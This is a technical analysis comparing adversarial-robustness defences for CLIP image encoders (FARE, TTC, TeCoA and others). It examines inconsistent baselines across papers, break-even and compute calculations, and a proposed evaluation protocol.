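Xing and colleagues compare FARE's right-hand cell with TTC's left-hand one. The two cells without exact figures are estimates. In captioning tests, images made to attack the original CLIP did no visible harm to systems with a FARE encoder. An attack designed for TTC reduced its robust accuracy to about 1% at 4/255. If both results carry over to classification at 1/255, FARE has the higher robust accuracy in each column, and TTC leads only on clean images.

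### Differences from FARE's own tests

The fine-tuned encoders in the TTC paper also differ from those Schlarmann and colleagues trained and tested. Kim and Um identify the encoder used for the TTC figures as ViT-B/32.

| | TTC paper | FARE paper |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ViT-B/32 | Mainly ViT-L/14 |
| Training images | 90% of Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Training attack | 2 PGD steps | 10 PGD steps |
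| Training budget | 1/255 or 4/255 | 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Test attack | PGD, 10 steps | APGD, two losses, 100 iterations each |
| Prompts | One template per class | Several templates per class, averaged |
| Zero-shot datasets | 16 | 13 |

The TTC and FARE papers share only 11 zero-shot datasets. ImageNet is a zero-shot dataset in the TTC paper and the training set in the FARE paper.

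Different prompts alone probably change clean accuracy by a few points. The undefended ViT-B/32 had a clean accuracy on ImageNet of 59.69% in the TTC paper and 62.2% in the FARE paper. Both papers used the same weights, so the difference must come from the prompts or some other detail of the set-up. A comparison that takes one row from each paper therefore starts with an error of about 2.5 points.

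Image size also affects the comparison. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 images at their original resolution, while Xing and colleagues first passed every image through CLIP's standard preprocessing. A CIFAR image at its original size has 3,072 values for the attacker to change, about a fiftieth as many as after preprocessing enlarges it. Xing and colleagues found that preprocessing strongly affects the results of fine-tuned encoders on these three datasets.

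Lengthening the attack seems to make little difference to TTC's average accuracy, but the effect varies by dataset. In *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, Brahma and Biswas ran TTC against 100 PGD steps at 1/255 on nine datasets and measured an average of 32.3%. Xing and colleagues' ten-step results on the same nine average 34.5%. Accuracy on Food101 fell from 57.8% with ten steps to 42.5% with 100, while on Oxford Pets it rose by more than two points.

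*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026), which introduced CSR, reports that TTC collapses under the stronger APGD attack. Its opening comparison is between PGD at 1/255 and APGD at 4/255, so the attack and its budget both change. TTC falls to 20.63% under plain PGD at 4/255, so the larger budget may explain much of the collapse.

### The same encoder, trained by its developers

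Schlarmann and colleagues also trained ViT-B/32 versions of FARE and TeCoA at 1/255, which removes the difference in architecture. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for both sets of tests.

| Encoder | Clean, TTC paper | Robust, TTC paper | Clean, FARE paper | Robust, FARE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.51 | 2.70 | 64.1 | 0.3 |
| TeCoA | 40.25 | 26.54 | 53.1 | 38.2 |
| FARE | 51.02 | 20.00 | 60.5 | 38.0 |

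The attack in the FARE paper is stronger and leaves the undefended CLIP with less accuracy, yet the fine-tuned encoders do far better there. FARE's robust accuracy is 18 points higher, and its clean accuracy falls by 3.6 points instead of 10.5. TeCoA's clean accuracy falls by 11.0 points instead of 21.3.

With these figures for FARE, TTC's advantage nearly disappears. TTC scores 39.17% against an attacker who doesn't know about it, while FARE scores 38.0% against an attacker who has its weights and uses a stronger attack. TTC's loss of clean accuracy, 1.8 points, is still slightly smaller than FARE's. The datasets differ, so a gap of a point or two in either direction doesn't show that one defence is better.

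The contrast is sharper at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues' ViT-B/32 version of FARE, trained at that budget, reached 48.6% on clean images and 21.9% under attack. The version in the TTC paper has almost the same clean accuracy, 46.17%, but only 3.67% under attack. Some of this gap must come from the choice of datasets and the smaller CIFAR and STL-10 images. The weak two-step training attack is another likely cause.

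Earlier work on PMG-AFT had also used Tiny-ImageNet and short training attacks, so Xing and colleagues did not necessarily set out to weaken the baselines. They also held back a tenth of the training images to evaluate the fine-tuned encoders, without consulting the zero-shot datasets, which is stricter than what Schlarmann and colleagues did. The results from Xing and colleagues are useful for learning how a given training set affects each loss, but not for choosing between TTC and a publicly available FARE encoder.

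### The retrained FARE on its training set

One baseline figure for FARE is hard to reconcile with how the method works. FARE trains an encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's embeddings, so its clean accuracy on the training set should stay the same or fall slightly. The table gives this accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuning | Training set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with labels (TTC paper) | Tiny-ImageNet | 57.64 | 77.06 |
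| TeCoA, 1/255 (TTC paper) | Tiny-ImageNet | 57.64 | 70.86 |
| FARE, 1/255 (TTC paper) | Tiny-ImageNet | 57.64 | 73.63 |
| FARE, 4/255 (TTC paper) | Tiny-ImageNet | 57.64 | 70.69 |
| FARE, 1/255, ViT-B/32 (FARE paper) | ImageNet | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| FARE, 4/255, ViT-B/32 (FARE paper) | ImageNet | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| FARE-2, ViT-L/14 (FARE paper) | ImageNet | 74.9 | 74.2 |

In the TTC paper, FARE raised clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 16 points. This was more than TeCoA gained using labels, and about four fifths of the gain from ordinary supervised training. FARE never raised clean accuracy on ImageNet in the FARE paper.

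If FARE's loss reached zero, the new encoder would make the same predictions as CLIP and score 57.64%. To reach 73.63%, it has to correct CLIP's answer on at least 16 of every 100 images. FARE's loss doesn't include the right answers, so drifting away from CLIP's embeddings should spoil more predictions than it corrects.

Image blur doesn't seem to explain the gain on Tiny-ImageNet. An encoder that ignores small pixel changes might cope better with the dataset's blurry 64-by-64-pixel images, but accuracy fell by more than ten points on the equally blurry CIFAR datasets. Selecting the best checkpoint on held-out Tiny-ImageNet images could only have picked out a gain that some checkpoints already had. A supervised term in the training loss would explain both the gain and the large drops in accuracy elsewhere, but nothing in the paper indicates that there was one. Xing and colleagues say only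 that they followed the objective functions in the original papers.

The gain remains unexplained. The public repository, *CLIP-Test-time-Counterattacks*, has a folder for the weights of fine-tuned encoders. Anyone with the weights for this FARE encoder could compute the average squared distance between its embeddings and CLIP's on clean Tiny-ImageNet images. A large distance would show that the training had optimised something other than FARE's loss, or had optimised that loss badly.

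The Carlini–Wagner attack results also contain a smaller error. FARE's robust accuracy is listed as 27.71% on both Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, but with that ImageNet figure the 16 datasets average 21.7%, not the printed 20.86%. An ImageNet figure of about 14.9% would give the printed average and be close to FARE's 14.00% under PGD. Someone probably copied the Tiny-ImageNet figure into the ImageNet cell.

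### One set of baselines in several papers

Later papers reuse these baselines. Brahma and Biswas report identical figures for TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE in their comparison with a new test-time method, Defend-CLIP. Kim and Um do the same for five datasets when they introduce MAC, and they state that the values come from the TTC paper's supplement. All the evidence in these three papers that FARE is weak therefore comes from one team's training runs, though someone who reads all three might think that three teams had found it separately.

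Reusing published figures is normal practice, saves compute and keeps results comparable, but readers trust an unexplained figure more each time it appears. In Kim and Um's five-dataset comparison, MAC reaches 36.83% under attack at 4/255 and the retrained FARE reaches 6.53%. That 30-point gap includes the effects of every difference described above.

Copying can also obscure the distinction between training and test data. Brahma and Biswas average over 15 datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, which isn't a zero-shot dataset for the fine-tuned encoders. This error slightly favours fine-tuning, raising FARE's clean average at 4/255 from 49.4% to 50.8%.

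Defend-CLIP works much like ReACT-CLIP. Across the 15 datasets, it reached 60.92% clean accuracy and 48.73% robust accuracy at 4/255, using the same settings at both budgets. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 52.86% under the Carlini–Wagner attack at 1/255 to 77.77% under PGD at 4/255. On EuroSAT, it classified 37.86% of attacked images correctly but only 31.11% of clean ones. A full-strength attack on the whole system can't produce either pattern, so these figures aren't comparable with FARE's direct-attack results.

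### How common attacks have to be

A defence that lowers clean accuracy pays off only if enough of the incoming images are attacked. Let $p$ be the share of attacked queries, $C$ and $R$ a system's clean and robust accuracy, and $C_0$ and $R_0$ the same figures for undefended CLIP. The system's overall accuracy is

$$A(p)=(1-p)\,C+p\,R$$

and it equals that of undefended CLIP when

$$p^*=\frac{C_0-C}{(C_0-C)+(R-R_0)}$$

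The retrained FARE at 1/255 loses 10.49 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 17.30 points on attacked images, so $p^*$ is 10.49/27.79, or about 38%. If a smaller share of images is attacked, an operator who counts every error equally does better with no defence.

| Defence at 1/255 | Clean loss | Robust gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, TTC paper | 21.3 | 23.8 | 47% |
| PMG-AFT, TTC paper | 19.2 | 26.1 | 42% |
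| FARE, TTC paper | 10.5 | 17.3 | 38% |
| TTC, defence-unaware attack | 1.8 | 36.5 | 5% |
| TeCoA, FARE paper | 11.0 | 37.9 | 22% |
| FARE, FARE paper | 3.6 | 37.7 | 9% |

Using the developers' own encoder lowers FARE's break-even share from 38% to 9%. The quality of the baseline therefore affects this calculation about as much as the choice between FARE and TTC does.

The shares are higher at 4/255. In the TTC paper's figures, they are 72% for TeCoA, 69% for PMG-AFT, 81% for FARE and 21% for TTC. Few services could expect most of their images to be adversarial.

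Now suppose that every attacker knows about TTC and can reduce its robust accuracy to zero. TTC is then worse than no defence at any share of attacks, because it still lowers clean accuracy. FARE overtakes it when

$$p>\frac{59.75-51.02}{(59.75-51.02)+20.00}\approx 30\%$$

With the FARE paper's figures, and each defence's clean loss measured against CLIP in the same tests, the threshold is about 5%.

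Errors on attacked images may do more harm than ordinary errors. If each does $w$ times as much harm, the robust gain in the formula for $p^*$ has to be multiplied by $w$. At $w=10$, the retrained FARE breaks even with undefended CLIP when about 6% of images are attacked, instead of 38%, and TeCoA when 8% are, instead of 47%. An operator who can't estimate the share of attacks or the relative harm of errors can't use the formula to choose a defence, but can still use it to see how common or harmful attacks would have to be for a defence to be worthwhile.

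### Averages and guaranteed minimums

The formula suits a service that handles many images of similar importance. If a search engine for holiday photographs mislabels an attacked image, one user gets a bad result. Attacks are probably rare, and the operator can reasonably trade a little robustness for better answers on unattacked images.

It suits a content filter much less well, because the people trying to get past the filter decide how many attacked images it receives, and they can learn about the defence and keep trying. The relevant figure for the operator is accuracy against the best-informed attacker, whatever the share of attacks. By that standard, PMG-AFT is the best of the retrained encoders, with 28.76%, although its clean accuracy is nearly nine points lower than FARE's.

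The robust accuracies in these papers are upper bounds averaged over images, so no figure guarantees a minimum. An attacker who doesn't mind which image gets through can try several. If a filter withstands the attack on 38% of images, and success on one image is independent of success on another, the probability that five different images all fail is 0.38⁵, or 0.8%. At a robust accuracy of 80%, all five would fail only about a third of the time. An operator facing such attackers also needs other safeguards, such as limits on repeated attempts or human review.

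### Compute before and after deployment

Nie and colleagues say adversarial fine-tuning takes a prohibitive amount of compute for large models, although FARE uses only about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. Whether that is a lot of compute depends on how many queries the encoder will process.

The earlier estimate of 14 million queries counted every forward and backward pass as a single unit. A finer count uses one forward pass through the image encoder as the unit. Computing a gradient for the pixels adds about one unit, and computing a gradient for the weights adds about one more. This count leaves out the text encoder and operations such as cropping.

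FARE uses 24 units of compute per training image, with 20 for the ten PGD steps, one for the target embedding and three for the weight update. Two epochs over 1.28 million images take about 61 million units.

TTC always embeds a noisy copy of the image, which takes one extra unit. If the gate starts the counterattack, the two gradient steps take four more units and the final classification takes one more. The table divides FARE's 61 million units by each defence's extra units per query.

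| Test-time defence | Extra units per query | Queries until equal to FARE's training |
|---|---|---|
| TTC, no counterattack | 1 | 61 million |
| ATAC, five views | 5 | 12 million |
| TTC, two steps | 6 | 10 million |
| TTE, nine views | 8 | 8 million |
| TTC, five steps | 12 | 5 million |
| MAC, two views | 21 | 3 million |
| R-TPT, 64 views | At least 63 | Under 1 million |

A service handling 100 queries a second reaches ten million queries in 28 hours, while one handling 10,000 a day takes almost three years. TTC's actual figure lies between its rows in the table, depending on how often its gate triggers the counterattack.

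Encoder size does not affect the relative compute of the two kinds of defence, because a larger encoder increases the compute for fine-tuning and for each extra pass at test time by the same factor. A large model is therefore not a reason to prefer test-time defences on compute alone, although fine-tuning also needs enough memory to hold the gradients for all the weights.

A team that trains ten versions to find good settings uses ten times as much training compute as a single run, and a new backbone needs new fine-tuning. But an operator who downloads a published FARE encoder does no training, so any test-time defence takes more total compute from the first query.

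A defence's running time depends on how much of its computation can run in parallel, as well as on the total amount. Brahma and Biswas measured 0.100 seconds per image for TTC, 0.102 for Defend-CLIP and 0.040 for AOM on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Defend-CLIP averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies, which a graphics card can process together. TTC's gradient steps must run one after another, so it can take as long as Defend-CLIP with fewer passes.

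### A protocol

A comparison that avoids these problems could proceed as follows.

1. Choose one encoder for all defences. ViT-L/14 is the obvious choice, because published FARE and TeCoA weights exist for it. Use the same prompts, image sizes and datasets throughout, and leave out any dataset on which one of the encoders was fine-tuned.
2. Use the developers' released weights. If retraining is necessary, first reproduce one of their published results. For FARE, a check of clean accuracy on the training set would have caught the 16-point gain.
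3. Fix every setting on separate data before testing. Keep the same threshold, number of steps and noise level for all datasets and attack budgets.
4. Attack public CLIP and give the resulting images to every system, fine-tuned ones included.
5. Attack each complete system directly, with the strongest attack available for that system. Add the images from step 4 and the unaltered images to the attacker's options, and count an image as robust only if every option fails.
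6. Plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy over a range of settings, with one curve per defence and attacker.
7. Report clean accuracy for each dataset, along with the number of test images.
8. Measure time and memory on one graphics card, for single images and for large batches.

Kim and Um's tests show why a defence's settings should be fixed in advance and checked on more than one encoder. They varied the budget of TTC's counterattack and measured robust accuracy against attacks with a budget of 4/255, averaged over ten datasets. The attacks used 100 PGD steps on the ViT encoders and ten on ResNet-50.

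| Encoder | TTC budget 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 23.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 11.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 25.8 |

A larger budget harms TTC on ViT-B/32 but helps it greatly on ViT-L/14. The budget also sets the strength of the gate's noise, so it affects which images TTC counterattacks. On ViT-L/14, the same defence scores 4.6% or 25.8% depending on the budget, so a researcher could choose the better figure after seeing the results.

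For step 5, a standard APGD attack is enough to test a fine-tuned encoder, but a test-time defence needs an attack written for it. Kim and Um describe one for MAC that runs the complete defence to compute the loss, treats the defence as having no effect when computing the gradient, and draws new random views at every step. This is a sensible starting point, but averaging over more draws and smoothing the gate would strengthen the attack.

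The curves in step 6 prevent a defence from winning through a convenient choice of setting. With a threshold of 0.35, TTC has a clean accuracy of 50.67%, close to the retrained FARE's 51.02%. Its robust accuracy under the original attack is then 44.35%, which puts its lead over that FARE at 24 points rather than 19. Under a defence-aware attack, TTC's robust accuracy might be near zero at every setting.

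A comparison should include the breakdown in step 7 as well as averages, because losses tend to be concentrated in a few datasets. Defend-CLIP's clean accuracy falls by only 3.5 points on average, but it falls by more than 11 points on both Food101 and EuroSAT, which together account for over 40% of the total loss. The average therefore understates the loss for someone who wants to classify food.

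Attacking test-time defences directly takes the most compute, which may be why so few papers do it. Testing TTC on 1,000 images from each of 16 datasets, with 200 attack iterations and 20 random draws per iteration, would require 64 million runs of the defence. At about eight units per run, the test would take over 500 million units, more than eight times as much as fine-tuning FARE. With 100 images per dataset, it would take about 50 million units, and the standard error of the average accuracy would still be at most 1.3 points, small enough to distinguish a robust accuracy of 39% from one of 1%.
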